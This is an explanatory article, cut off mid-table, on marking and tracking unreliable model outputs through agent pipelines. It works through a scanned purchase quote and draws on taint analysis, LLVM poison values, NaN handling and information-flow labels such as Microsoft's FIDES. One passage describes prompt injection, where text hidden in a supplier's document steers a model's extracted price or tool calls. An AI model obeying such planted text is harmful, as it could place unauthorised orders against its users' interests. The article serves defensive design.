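# Marking and tracking unreliable AI model outputs through agent pipelines

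## What has to be tracked, and why

An agent pipeline is a program in which AI models, ordinary code and software tools pass results to one another to complete a task, such as processing an invoice or answering an e-mail. The models are usually large language models, which take in text, and often images, and produce text. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can request by name, such as a database search or an ordering form. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as a loop. The program sends the conversation so far to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If the model returns a request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer.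 Only the program can run a tool, so engineers can add a check there to decide whether each request is carried out.

Models make mistakes, and the step that receives a wrong output usually cannot tell it from a right one. One remedy is to mark any output that may be unreliable and carry the mark into everything later steps compute from it. The idea is older than language models. Compilers, which translate source code into machine code, use a special value for the result of an erroneous operation. Security engineers label data that enters a program from outside so that it cannot reach a dangerous command unnoticed. How much either technique helps in an agent pipeline depends on what the mark records.

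### A purchase in four steps

A company wants to buy 1,000 units of a part and has budgeted €50,000. A supplier sends a quote on paper, and somebody scans it. An extraction model reads the scan and returns two fields, a unit price of €42 and a quantity of 1,000. Ordinary code multiplies them and gets €42,000. A second model, the budget model, compares this total with the budget and recommends buying. A tool then places the order.

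Now suppose the supplier printed €92, but a faint scan made the 9 look like a 4. Every later step runs as before, because each one works correctly on the number it receives.

| Step | Carried out by | Output after the misreading | Output the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the quote | Extraction model | €42 each, 1,000 units | €92 each, 1,000 units |
| Multiply | Code | €42,000 | €92,000 |
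| Compare with €50,000 | Budget model | Within budget, buy | Over budget, do not buy |
| Order | Tool | Order for 1,000 units | No order |

The error changes form as it moves through the pipeline. At the start it is one digit, which anyone can check by comparing the price field with the paper quote. The €42,000 total doesn't appear on the quote, so a person checking it must know to divide by the quantity first. The recommendation may be a sentence with no figures, such as "the purchase is within budget". The order might contain only a part number and the correct quantity. Nothing in the later text leads back to the price field or the scan.

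Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, illustrate a close parallel from financial analysis, in which an agent reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next agent uses that figure to compute a yearly rise of 8.3%, another writes a sentence about cost pressure and supply-chain disruption, and a reviewing agent without access to the source documents approves the text. Each agent receives only its predecessor's text, with no provenance or confidence score, and the mistake becomes harder to detect as the text changes form. Singh and Pawar planted the errors in their experiments, so their results cover what happens to an error, not how often models make one. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) also reports that errors compound across stages when a pipeline lacks clear roles and checks.

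### Origin, influence and reliability

Deciding whether to trust the €42,000 involves several questions. One is where the value came from, which its provenance records. *PROV-Overview* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the things, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which people can use to assess its reliability. Someone still has to make that assessment. The total's provenance runs from the scan through the extraction model to two fields and a multiplication. The record would list exactly the same sources and steps if the model had correctly read €92. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping in AI agents, makes the general point that a derivation link establishes the lineage of some content but not whether the step that transformed it was correct. The survey also separates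 influence from support, since a tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it.

A separate label, taint, marks values that an untrusted party could have influenced. The quote comes from outside the company, so the price, the quantity and the total are all tainted, whether or not the supplier did anything improper. A correctly read €92 would be tainted too. The label doesn't indicate how likely it is that somebody actually influenced the value.

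The pipeline also has to track reliability, meaning how likely the value is to be wrong. Reliability is a matter of degree and varies with the quality of the scan, the model and the kind of field. A value can be free of taint and still unreliable. Costa and colleagues, whose system tracks taint, note that language models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack. If the company's own staff had typed and scanned the price sheet, a policy that trusts internal documents would leave the price unmarked, but the model could misread the faint 9 just as easily.

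These questions are easy to confuse partly because research communities use different words for the same object. Wang and colleagues observe that a retrieved passage is called evidence in work on attribution, context in work on retrieval and a taint source in work on security. The scanned quote is all three at once. If a pipeline stores only a single "unverified" flag next to the total, it is unclear which of these roles the flag refers to, and an engineer who later wants to remove the flag will not know what would justify removing it.

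### Reported failures, silent mistakes and manipulation

The price can go wrong in several ways, and the easiest to handle is a failure that the pipeline has on record. If the extraction model cannot read the field, it returns an error or an empty field, and the program can stop there. This works only as long as the program keeps the failure distinct from ordinary values. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReceiptBench, a test set of 10,656 receipts, tickets and hotel bills in which a model is supposed to return an empty string for a missing field. Many fields are legitimately empty; a restaurant receipt, for example, has no place of departure. An empty string can therefore mean that the document lacks the field or that the model failed to find it. For amounts of money, the scoring rules also treat zero and an empty string as equal. That is reasonable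 in a benchmark, where models should not lose points for differences of format. In the purchasing pipeline, the same convention would turn an unreadable price into a price of €0, and the resulting total of €0 would pass the budget comparison.

The misread 9 is worse, because it leaves no sign of failure. The field has the right name and contains a plausible number. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) describes this pattern in two sets of receipts, where recognition errors in dates, addresses and amounts could leave the field identifiable but lose the exact value. The observation comes from an informal inspection of outputs, with no count of cases, but it is enough to show why an engineer who checks only that a price field is present learns little about the price.

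Part of the cause is how newer systems process text in images. Older optical character recognition converts an image to characters in a separate step. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, combine what is visible with what the surrounding language makes likely. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, attributes strong results on clean modern pages to this use of context and warns that it may become a liability on badly degraded ones. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tested the effect more directly by altering characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts and comparing five vision-language models with two traditional recognition systems. All five models deviated more from the displayed text than either traditional system did. Old documents and ancient languages are a harsher test than a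 printed price quote, so the size of the effect may differ there, but fluent, well-formed output is still weak evidence that the model read what was on the page.

Models misread or omit fields often enough to matter. In *OCR or Not?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested models released in 2024 and 2025 on supply-chain and finance documents. The best average F1 score was 76.8%, or 78.9% after they improved the instructions. F1 reflects both the share of extracted fields that are right and the share of the document's fields that the model recovered. Current models may well do better. The score also combines empty fields with wrong ones, so it cannot give the rate of silent mistakes, which a purchasing department would most want to know.

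The remaining form is manipulation. Prompt injection is text hidden in data that a model reads as an instruction. It is possible because the program, in the loop described above, joins the user's request, the tool results and the contents of documents into one string, and the model has no dependable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Anyone who can put text into a document that the pipeline will process can therefore try to steer what the model returns or which tool it requests. In the purchasing example, text hidden in the supplier's quote could change the extracted price or the recommendation.

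A manipulated price and a misread one may look identical downstream, but they need different treatment. A sharper scan makes a faint digit easier to read, but it doesn't remove planted text and only reproduces it more faithfully. An error rate measured on ordinary quotes helps predict errors on other ordinary quotes, but not on a document written to defeat the model. The distinction matters less at the ordering tool. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a guide for developers, gives the rule of thumb that a model's mistake or an injected instruction can cause anything the agent could do at a user's request. Safeguards against an order for 1,000 overpriced parts therefore have to cover both causes.

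### The parts of a marking scheme

The vocabulary for such guards comes from dynamic taint analysis, a technique for tracking which values in a running program depend on chosen inputs. A source is a place where marked data enters, and a sink is an action that must not use marked data unchecked. A propagation rule determines each result's mark from the marks of its inputs. Clearing removes a mark, normally after a check.

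*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, by Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, shows the mechanism on a three-line program. The program doubles an input of 20 to get 40, adds 5 to get 45, and then tries to jump to the instruction at address 45. The input is tainted and the constants 2 and 5 are not. If *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the marks of two operands, the mark of the result is "*t*₁ or *t*₂", so one tainted operand is enough to taint the result. Both 40 and 45 are therefore tainted, and the machine halts at the jump because the policy forbids jumping to a tainted address. The purchasing pipeline works the same way. The mark enters with the scan and passes to the price and quantity, then to the total. The ordering tool is the sink, as the jump is in the program.

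For agents, *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose result may contain content an attacker controls, such as a web search or an e-mail reader, and a sink as any tool whose use may affect security, such as sending mail or running code. Those definitions suit taint, but if the mark is to cover reliability as well, every model call is also a source, because it can introduce an error of its own. The extraction model is then a source even when the scan comes from a trusted colleague, and so is the budget model, which could get the comparison wrong after receiving a correct total.

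Anyone who builds a marking scheme has to decide what the mark means, how it spreads, what clears it and what it forbids. The scripting language Perl has long had working rules for all four in its taint mode, and it helps to apply them to the purchase.

In taint mode, the mark means that data came from outside the program, for instance from a file or the command line, but a mark can mean other things. *Extracting Clean Performance Models from Tainted Programs* (2020) uses the same kinds of sources, propagation policy and sinks to model program performance, which has nothing to do with attackers. The mechanism works the same way whatever the mark means, so the designer has to define its meaning.

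In Perl, one tainted value generally taints the whole expression that contains it. A conditional that picks between two fixed strings is an exception, because the chosen string is untainted even if a tainted value decided the choice. The budget model's task has this form, since the total determines whether the output is "buy" or "do not buy". Under the exception, the recommendation would be untainted, and the misread price would reach the ordering tool unmarked.

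Clearing marks correctly is harder than adding them, as Schwartz and colleagues point out. If marks are never cleared, they accumulate on more and more values, but clearing them carelessly removes the protection. A Perl programmer clears a value mainly by extracting it with a pattern, such as one that admits only letters, digits and a few harmless symbols. Perl doesn't check whether the pattern is strict enough, so a pattern that matches everything also clears the mark. A check can justify clearing a mark only if it tests for the problem that the mark stands for. A good pattern can keep dangerous characters out of a system command, but it can't show whether the price is right, because €42 and €92 both match any pattern for an amount in euros.

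Taint mode stops the program with a fatal error when tainted data reaches a command that starts a shell or changes files, directories or processes, but it lets the program print the same data. An equivalent policy for the purchase would let the pipeline show the €42,000 to a buyer but stop it from placing the order. In the scheme that Microsoft describes, a policy check before each tool call can also ask a human to decide. The designer still has to list every sink. Schwartz and colleagues warn that taint analysis may raise an alarm only when the program uses a corrupted value, some time after the corruption, and that the alarm does not undo anything the program did in between. If the purchasing pipeline had already reserved the money or written to the supplier, blocking the order would not reverse either action.

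## How compilers mark a bad value

To avoid blocking an order too late, a program could stop as soon as the extraction model flags a field as unreadable. But that would also discard the fields the model could read, and halt purchases that the unreadable field didn't affect. Alternatively, the program could mark the value as bad, continue, and stop only where something depends on that value. Compiler engineers have worked out exact rules for such values, though they got some of them wrong for years.

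### Why LLVM lets some errors wait

LLVM is a widely used compiler framework. Compilers for C, C++, Swift and Rust translate source code into LLVM's intermediate language, and LLVM optimises the program in that form before producing machine code. Some operations in the intermediate language have no defined result for certain inputs, which is called undefined behaviour. According to LLVM's manual on the subject, undefined behaviour can be immediate or deferred.

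Immediate undefined behaviour covers operations that make most processors stop with an error, such as division by zero. If a program performs one, the compiler doesn't have to preserve anything the program does, even before that operation. In one of the manual's examples, a function prints a message and then reaches an undefined operation, so the compiler may delete the printing.

Immediate undefined behaviour hinders optimisation, because a program is often faster if it runs a computation before it is clear whether the result is needed. *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a loop that stores *x* + 1 in each of *n* array elements. The sum is the same on every pass, so computing it once before the loop would be faster. But if *n* is zero, the original program never performs the addition. Suppose *x* is also 2,147,483,647, the largest signed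 32-bit integer, so that adding 1 overflows. If overflow were immediate undefined behaviour, moving the addition would break a correct program.

LLVM therefore lets the addition go ahead and marks the result if it is bad. Its "add nsw" ("no signed wrap") instruction returns the sum if it fits, and a poison value if the signed addition overflows. When *n* is zero, nothing uses the poison value and the program behaves as before. LLVM cannot handle division by zero this way, because the processor may stop at the division, before any later instruction could take account of a mark.

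### How poison spreads and where it stops

Most instructions return poison if any of their inputs is poison. If *a* + *b* overflows in an "add nsw", adding *c* to the result gives poison whatever *c* is. *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR* (Lobo, McIver and colleagues, 2026) gives a 16-bit example. Adding 1 to 65,535 overflows, and subtracting 1 again still gives poison in LLVM, even though wrapping arithmetic would return to 65,535.

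The rule is coarser than it has to be. The bitwise "and" of any ordinary number with zero is zero, but the "and" of poison with zero is poison. In *RFC*, a proposal to LLVM's developers, Lopes (2016) considered marking individual bits instead of whole values, so that an unknown number times zero would be zero. He tried two versions with a tool that checks optimisations, and many existing optimisations became wrong, including rewriting *x*(1 + *y*) as *x* + *xy*. He recommended treating each value as either entirely poison or not poison at all.

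The instruction "select" is an important exception. It takes a condition and two values, and returns one of the values. The result is poison only if the condition or the chosen value is poison. The manual's example is a function that returns "is *x* greater than *y*?" when *x* is not zero, and false otherwise. If *x* is 0 and *y* is poison, the comparison yields poison, but select returns false because it does not choose the comparison. If the compiler replaced the select with "*x* is not zero and *x* is greater than *y*", the result would be poison, since "and" has no such exception. The substitution is tempting because the two versions agree on all ordinary inputs. Lee and colleagues found that different parts of LLVM followed different rules for select.

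A select with a poison condition produces a poison result even if both values it chooses between are sound. It has no equivalent of Perl's exception for conditionals that pick between fixed strings.

A branch also depends on a condition, but it chooses which instructions run next, so there is no single result to mark. In LLVM, branching on poison is immediate undefined behaviour, as are dividing by poison and writing to a poison address. A program may still store poison at a valid address and load it later. LLVM stops deferring undefined behaviour when the bad value would decide what the program does or which part of memory it touches.

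### Undef and freeze

LLVM has another deferred error value, undef, which its designers introduced to represent uninitialised memory. An undef can be any value of its type, and each use may take a different one. If *x* is an undef integer, 2 × *x* is always even, but *x* + *x* may be odd because the two uses of *x* can differ. A compiler that replaces the multiplication with an addition, which is faster on some processors, therefore changes the program's possible results.

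A more serious problem is that checking an undef value doesn't protect later uses of it. Lee and colleagues describe a program that tests whether *k* is zero and, if it isn't, enters a loop that may compute 1/*k*. If the compiler moves the division in front of the loop, the division still comes after the test, but an undef *k* can be nonzero in the test and zero in the division. LLVM used to make this change and stopped after it led to wrong machine code.

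Undef is also too weak for some optimisations, as Regehr explains in *Taming Undefined Behavior in LLVM*, a blog post that shares its title with the paper. Compiler engineers want to simplify "*x* + 1 > *x*" to "true" for additions that are not supposed to overflow. If overflow produced undef, the comparison would have to be false when *x* is the largest 32-bit integer, because no 32-bit value exceeds it. If overflow produces poison, the comparison also becomes poison, and the compiler may replace it with "true".

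The "freeze" instruction stops poison and undef from spreading. It passes an ordinary value through unchanged. Given poison or undef, it returns an arbitrary value of the right type, and every use of that result gets the same value. For example, adding a frozen integer to itself always gives an even number. Two freezes of the same poison may return different values, so the compiler must not move a freeze from before a loop to inside it, where each pass could produce a new value.

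The manual puts these in order: immediate undefined behaviour, poison, undef, frozen poison, concrete value. A compiler may replace a value with one that comes later in the order, but never with an earlier one. Lobo and colleagues define the order precisely for the values after poison, writing each as a pair (*S*, *τ*), where *S* is a non-empty set of possible bit patterns and *τ* records whether the value is stable. All uses of a stable value get the same member of *S*, while each use of an unstable value may get a different one. The pair (*S*′, *τ*′) can replace (*S*, *τ*) if *S*′ is a subset of *S* and *τ*′ is at least as stable as *τ*. For a two-bit integer, undef is ({00, 01, 10, 11}, unstable). Freezing it changes only *τ*, to stable, and the ordinary number 1 is ({01}, stable).

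### The 2017 redesign and the attempt to remove undef

These rules were introduced to fix an inconsistency. Lee and colleagues used two textbook optimisations to show that, before 2017, different parts of LLVM made contradictory assumptions about what a branch on poison means.

Loop unswitching takes a test that gives the same answer on every pass and moves it in front of the loop, so the test runs even if the loop body would never have run. This is safe only if branching on poison just sends the program in an arbitrary direction. Global value numbering finds expressions that must be equal and keeps one of them. Inside a block that runs only if *x* + 1 equals *y*, it can replace a computation of *x* + 1 with *y*. If *y* is poison and the branch can go in an arbitrary direction, the program may enter the block and use poison where it used to have a good number. Global value numbering is therefore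 correct only if branching on poison is undefined behaviour. LLVM performed both optimisations, and the combination could turn a correct program into wrong machine code.

The redesign made branching on poison undefined and required loop unswitching to freeze the condition before moving it. It also proposed removing undef, because programmers found two kinds of deferred error too hard to reason about. The prototype changed 578 lines of LLVM. In Lopes's reported measurements of the proposal, run and compile times mostly stayed within about 1% of the old ones, and memory use generally rose by about 1%, with a maximum of 8% in one program.

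Undef proved harder to remove than the proposal suggested. Lobo and colleagues count 302 uses that developers removed from LLVM's code between versions 10 and 21, or 58% of the total. Most of the remaining uses come from reading uninitialised memory. Declaring such memory to be poison would cause problems wherever a program packs several small fields into one 32-bit word. To set one field, the program loads the whole word, changes a few bits and stores it back. If any bit is poison, the whole loaded word is poison, including fields that already had good values. Freezing the loaded word doesn't help, because it replaces the good fields with arbitrary bits as well.

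Their proposal adds a "freezing load", which freezes only the poison bits of the word it reads. It also adds a type for raw memory data that records poison bit by bit, so that a program can copy memory without spreading poison. They tested the proposal on 20 programs with 6.0 million lines of code. Using the new type slowed programs by 0.8% on average, or 0.2% in a variant that lets loads convert between types. Changing uninitialised memory to poison made no difference on average. LLVM has since merged a first patch for the new type and chosen to allow the conversions. Its manual still lists undef, as a deprecated value reserved for uninitialised memory.

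A record passed through a pipeline behaves like the packed word. If an unreadable quantity causes the pipeline to mark a whole purchase record as bad, later steps lose the good price too, and splitting the record afterwards does not recover it. The pipeline has to mark the individual field before it assembles the record.

### NaN and the comparison that lets it through

Most programmers have met a simpler relative of poison. In floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions and very large numbers, an invalid operation such as 0/0 returns NaN, short for "not a number". Arithmetic on a NaN normally gives another NaN. Unlike poison, which exists only in the compiler's intermediate forms, a NaN is present while the program runs, so the program can test for it. The mark nevertheless disappears easily, and one of the easiest places to lose it is a safety check:

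```
if risk > limit then block
```

If an earlier step made the risk NaN, the comparison is false, because a NaN is neither greater than, less than nor equal to any number, so the program does not block. If the check is instead written as "if risk <= limit then proceed, else block", it does stop a NaN, since that comparison is false too. The two versions behave identically on ordinary numbers, so tests that use only those will not reveal the difference. The floating-point standard from the engineering association IEEE (2019) lists "less than or equal" and "not greater than" as separate comparisons for this reason. It also provides a direct test, isNaN, so the safest version of the check blocks explicitly if the risk is NaN or above the limit.

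A comparison loses a NaN because it can return only true or false. In the purchasing pipeline, the line "if total > 50000 then block" would let a NaN total through to the ordering tool, because the comparison returns false. In LLVM, by contrast, a comparison with poison returns poison, so the mark survives until the branch.

Functions that pick the smaller or larger of two numbers can also lose the mark. Chen (2017), in *The Removal/Demotion of MinNum and MaxNum Operations from IEEE 754™-2018*, compared how languages and processors handle them. The C standard of 2011 treats a NaN as missing data, so the larger of 1 and NaN is 1. Java returns NaN. IBM's Power processors have instructions for both behaviours. If a pipeline in C picks the cheapest of several quotes this way, it skips a NaN price without warning, even though the unreadable quote might have been cheaper than the one it reports.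 Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose, since, as Chen notes, the NaN is sometimes the most interesting entry in a list and sometimes the least.

The 2008 edition of the standard mixed the two approaches. It distinguished quiet NaNs, which only spread, from signalling NaNs, which trigger an error on first use and then become quiet. Its minimum and maximum operations dropped quiet NaNs but returned a quiet NaN when given a signalling one, so the answer depended on the order of the operations. Chen gives the example of an ARM instruction that finds the maximum of 1, 2, 3 and a signalling NaN by comparing pairs. The first pair gives 2, and the second pair, 3 and the signalling NaN, gives a quiet NaN. The last comparison drops the quiet NaN and returns 2 instead of 3. The instruction does signal an invalid operation, but a program that checks only the returned number gets the wrong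 maximum.

The 2019 IEEE standard replaced these minimum and maximum operations with two sets that differ mainly in how they treat NaN, according to the C FP group's *Min-max functions* (2020), a proposal for the C language. In *Rollup merge of #91008*, a change to the Rust language's library, Urgau quotes the definition of the new "minimum", which returns a NaN if either operand is one. The name of the operation now has to show whether it spreads or skips a NaN. An engineer who combines marked model outputs by taking the lowest, highest or most common answer also has to choose whether to spread the mark or skip the marked outputs, and ordinary library functions may already do one or the other.

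### A mark beside the value

NaN works because floating-point formats reserve some bit patterns that do not stand for numbers. Ordinary integers use every bit pattern for a number, so Intel's Itanium processors added one bit to each general-purpose register, the NaT ("not a thing") bit. This bit let a compiler move a load from memory ahead of the test that decided whether the program needed the data. If the early load would have caused a fault, the processor set the NaT bit instead, and later arithmetic passed the bit on to its results. A check instruction at the point where the program needed the value tested the bit and, if it was set, jumped to recovery code that could repeat the load.

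A quantity field that accepts only whole numbers has the same limitation as an integer register. An unreadable quantity would have to be stored as an ordinary number, like the unreadable price that became €0. A separate status field next to the number avoids this. It can also mark a number that the model did read but that still needs a mark. A NaN cannot do this because it replaces the number.

### An unreadable quantity in the purchase

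LLVM's designers wrote its rules for optimising programs, not for handling AI models, so the parallel with an agent pipeline is only an analogy. But the rules do separate several cases that are easy to confuse in a pipeline.

| In LLVM | Rule | Closest parallel in the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate undefined behaviour | The program loses all guarantees | Placing an order that depends on an unreadable quantity |
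| Poison | Most results computed from it are poison too | A quantity that the model reports as unreadable |
| Undef | Each use may see a different value | Asking the model for the quantity again at each step |
| Frozen poison | Arbitrary value, the same for all users | Storing one answer and using it everywhere |
| Concrete value | Ordinary number | A quantity with no mark, whether right or wrong |

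If a smudge covers the quantity on the quote, the extraction model marks that field as unreadable. The unit price of €42 is still usable, but the total and its comparison with the €50,000 budget are also marked unreadable. The ordering tool then does not place the order, and a buyer who checks the record only has to fill in the quantity. If the program had stopped at the extraction step, the buyer would have had to start from the scan.

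Now suppose the company has a fixed-price contract and pays €40,000 whatever quantity it takes. The code chooses between the fixed price and price times quantity, as select chooses between two values. If it chooses the fixed price, the total is a sound €40,000 and the budget comparison can go ahead. But if a model could not determine the type of contract, the condition for that choice is unreadable, and so is the total. If the order form also needs a quantity, that field is still unreadable even with a fixed price.

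Asking a model again each time a value is needed is risky because its answers may differ. The budget step might ask for the quantity, receive 1,000 and approve a total of €42,000. The ordering tool might then ask again, receive 10,000 and place an order worth €420,000. The budget check would have worked correctly on the number it received, just as the test for zero did in the program that divided by *k*. A model's answers are not arbitrary in the way undef is, and repeated answers may well agree, but checking one answer does not guarantee anything about the next.

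Storing the first answer solves that problem. If the stored quantity is 1,000, the budget step and the ordering tool both use it, and the order costs what the budget step approved. The quantity in the paper may still be 10,000, because storage, like freeze, makes the value consistent but not necessarily correct. The answer also has to be stored once for the whole pipeline, because two agents that each store their own can again end up with different quantities. Freeze discards the mark along with the uncertainty about which value to use, but a pipeline should keep the mark with the stored number and remove the mark only on evidence that the number is right.

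### Where the analogy ends

Operations produce poison under failure conditions that the designers have defined. An "add nsw" yields poison if and only if the signed sum overflows. An extraction model has no comparable rule for detecting that it has mistaken a 9 for a 4. In LLVM's order, the misread €42 would be a concrete value, ranked as if nothing were wrong with it. A scheme modelled on poison catches only the failures that a component reports, so silent mistakes need another kind of mark, such as a trust label or an estimate of reliability.

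Poison also serves a different purpose from a mark on unreliable model output. Regehr describes undefined behaviour in the intermediate language as a way to express that "we don't care about this situation which has been proved to not occur". For example, a Swift compiler must catch integer overflow, but where it can show that an addition never overflows, it drops the check and uses an addition that would yield poison if it overflowed. Model errors, by contrast, do occur, and the pipeline exists partly to deal with them.

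Because the compiler assumes that correct programs never depend on poison, it may replace poison with any value that makes the code faster. Under that rule, an optimiser could fill in the unreadable quantity as 1, compute a total of €42 and approve the purchase. A pipeline needs the opposite rule, that nothing may replace a marked value with an ordinary one without a reason to believe the new value. Its designer also cannot copy LLVM's rule that branching on poison is undefined behaviour, because undefined behaviour does not guarantee that the program stops, and a compiler may remove the check that would have stopped it. The ordering tool has to refuse a marked quantity explicitly, in code that runs every time.

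## How trust labels travel through an agent

A trust label depends on where a value came from, so unlike poison, it can be applied without a reported failure. Researchers worked out rules for combining these labels in the 1970s, mainly to protect military data on shared computers, and recent agent systems use those rules almost unchanged.

### Denning's lattice

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) assigned every file, variable and user to a security class and specified which classes may pass information to which others. When a result is computed from two values, their classes determine its class, whatever the computation. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a forbidden flow.

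Denning derived most of the structure from the need for consistency. If a program may copy *a* to *b* and then *b* to *c*, forbidding a direct copy from *a* to *c* achieves nothing, so the direct copy must be permitted too. If a system permits *c* := *a* + *b* but forbids *c* := *a*, a program can set *b* to zero and run the addition to copy *a* anyway. The class of a result must therefore be at least as restrictive as the class of each input. It must also be no more restrictive than that requires, because a place that may receive *a* and *b* separately could combine them itself.

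Together these conditions define the join, the least restrictive label that covers both inputs. Labels ordered this way form a lattice. A full lattice also has a meet, the mirror image of the join, but Costa and colleagues note that their agents need only the join.

The smallest useful lattice for integrity has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). The order T ⊑ U means that trusted data may flow to untrusted places but not the reverse. The join, ⊔, gives T only if both inputs are T, which is the same as the "or" rule of taint analysis.

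In a richer lattice, each value's label is the set of people who could have written it. The join of two labels is their union, so the label of a combined value includes everyone who could have contributed to it. In the purchase, the price has the label {supplier} and the budget has {finance}, so their comparison has {supplier, finance}. The company could then accept orders that depend on a supplier it has a contract with and refuse those that depend on a stranger, which it couldn't do if both were labeled only "untrusted".

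Confidentiality labels work the opposite way. Each label lists the people who may read a value, and the join of two labels is their intersection. If the buyer, the finance department and the supplier may read the quote, but only the buyer and finance may read the budget, then only the buyer and finance may read a comparison of the two. An agent that writes "your price is €8,000 below our limit" to the supplier violates that label. A system can track both trust and confidentiality by giving each value a label for each and joining the two kinds of label separately.

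### Biba's integrity levels

Denning's examples mostly concern secrets. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force, deals with corrupted data. One of its examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many harmless programs need to read it, but a malicious change could disrupt logistics in a national emergency. A single secrecy level cannot let everyone read the data while letting almost no one change it, so Biba also gave the data an integrity level, based on the damage that sabotage could cause.

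Integrity in this sense means that a system keeps to a defined code of behaviour. A system can have integrity even if that code is a bad one, and someone outside the system has to establish that the program worked properly to begin with.

One of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, closely resembles what happens in an agent. Whenever a program reads an object, its own integrity level falls to the lower of the two:

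new level of program = min(level of program, level of object)

The program may then change only objects at or below its new level. Biba proved that along any chain of reads and writes, the last object's level cannot be higher than the first's. He takes the minimum because his scale runs from low to high integrity. If T is placed below U, the same operation is a join.

MITRE's report calls the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable". A program that reads one low-integrity object can lose permission to change the objects it needs, and the only remedy is to restart it. A variant lets the program change any object, but whatever it changes drops to the program's level. This makes improper changes visible but doesn't prevent them. Biba considered the variant a poor fit for computer systems because every level could eventually sink to the lowest. It might be good enough for a draft that a buyer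 will review, but not for an order that the supplier starts to fill.

Integrity also differs from secrecy. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides on Biba's model, points out that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce low-integrity information without reading any. For example, if a model misreads the price in a trusted scan, the join of its input labels is still T, so the wrong price is labeled as trusted. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because they assume that the models are trusted. A pipeline that tracks sets of writers could count each model as a writer. The price would then have the label {supplier, extraction model}, and the recommendation's label would include both models, the supplier and the finance department.

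### Explicit and implicit flows

One value can influence another without being copied into it. Denning calls a flow explicit if a statement directly transfers information into a variable, and implicit if a condition decides whether such a statement runs. For example, "if *a* = 0 then *b* := *c*" causes an explicit flow from *c* to *b* when *a* is zero. It also causes an implicit flow from *a* to *b* whether or not *a* is zero, because someone who sees that *b* has not changed may learn that *a* was not zero.

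Fenton, whose work Denning builds on, proposed a machine that also labels the program counter, the register that keeps track of the current instruction. When the program enters a conditional, the machine joins the condition's label to the program counter's label, and every assignment inside the conditional takes on the result. In the purchase, the word "buy" would then carry the label of the total that led to it. But Fenton also found a short program that defeats the method when labels change at run time:

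```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose *a* is secret and the constants are public.

| Secret *a* | After the second line | After the third line |
|---|---|---|
| true | *c* is false, public | *b* is true, public |
| false | *c* is true, secret | *b* is false, public |

In both cases *b* ends up equal to *a* and has a public label. When *a* is true, the program skips the assignment to *c*, so nothing raises the label of *c*, even though skipping the assignment reveals *a*. One remedy is to restore *c* to its old value and label after the conditional. In Denning's remedy, the compiler finds every variable that the skipped code could have changed and inserts instructions that raise those variables' labels. This requires the program's text in advance, which doesn't exist for an agent that chooses its next tool as it goes.

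A stronger goal is to rule out influence of either kind. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a compile-time check that can prove that a program's supposedly nonconfidential results don't depend on confidential input. The general property, called non-interference, requires that two runs whose inputs differ only in their confidential parts produce the same nonconfidential outputs. For integrity, two runs whose inputs differ only in their untrusted parts must produce the same trusted outputs.

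### The FIDES loop

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, adds labels to the ordinary agent loop. They present the loop and the planner, which decides the next step, as separate algorithms. Merged and slightly simplified, the basic version is:

```
 1  context := trusted
 2  for each new message m with label L:
 3      add m to the history
 4      context := join(context, L)
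 5      if m comes from the user or a tool:
 6          reply := model(history)
 7          label(reply) := context
 8      if m requests a tool call:
 9          give the tool name and every argument the label L
10          if the policy refuses the call, stop
11          result := run the tool
12          R := join(L, labels of all data the tool may read)
13          give R to the result and to all data the tool may write
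14      if m is a final answer:
15          return it with label L
```

The user's message is normally trusted, so the context starts trusted. Line 4 is another form of the low-water mark, because the context's label is the join of the labels of every message so far and no later message can make it more trusted. Line 7 gives the model's reply the label of the whole context, because nothing in the loop shows which messages the model relied on. The reply then returns to line 2 as the next message. If it requests a tool, line 9 gives its label to the tool name and the arguments, so a tool that the model chose after reading untrusted text counts as an untrusted choice.

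The policy check on line 10 comes before the tool runs. In the version that Costa and colleagues tested, a blocked call did not end the run. The model received a message that the call was blocked, and it could then try something else. Line 13 labels the tool's result and any stored data the tool may have changed, so the label is still there if a later step reads that data back.

One example policy permits a consequential call only if the tool choice and all the arguments are trusted. On its own, this policy lets an agent disclose secrets, but only when no untrusted data influenced the decision, so the disclosure is presumably what the user wanted. Security researchers call this restriction robust declassification. A second example policy permits a call that sends information out only if every recipient is allowed to read that information. On its own, this policy doesn't stop an injected instruction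 from triggering a message, but it limits what the message can disclose.

### The purchase under the loop

Suppose one agent handles the purchase, and its tools are the extraction model, the multiplication, the budget lookup and the order. The scanned quote is untrusted, and the buyer, finance and the supplier may read it. The budget is trusted, but the supplier is not allowed to see it.

| Message | Integrity | Who may read it |
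|---|---|---|
| Buyer asks for 1,000 parts if the budget allows | Trusted | Anyone |
| Model requests the quote | Trusted | Anyone |
| Tool returns €42 and 1,000 units | Untrusted | Buyer, finance, supplier |
| Model requests the multiplication | Untrusted | Buyer, finance, supplier |
| Tool returns €42,000 | Untrusted | Buyer, finance, supplier |
| Model requests the budget | Untrusted | Buyer, finance, supplier |
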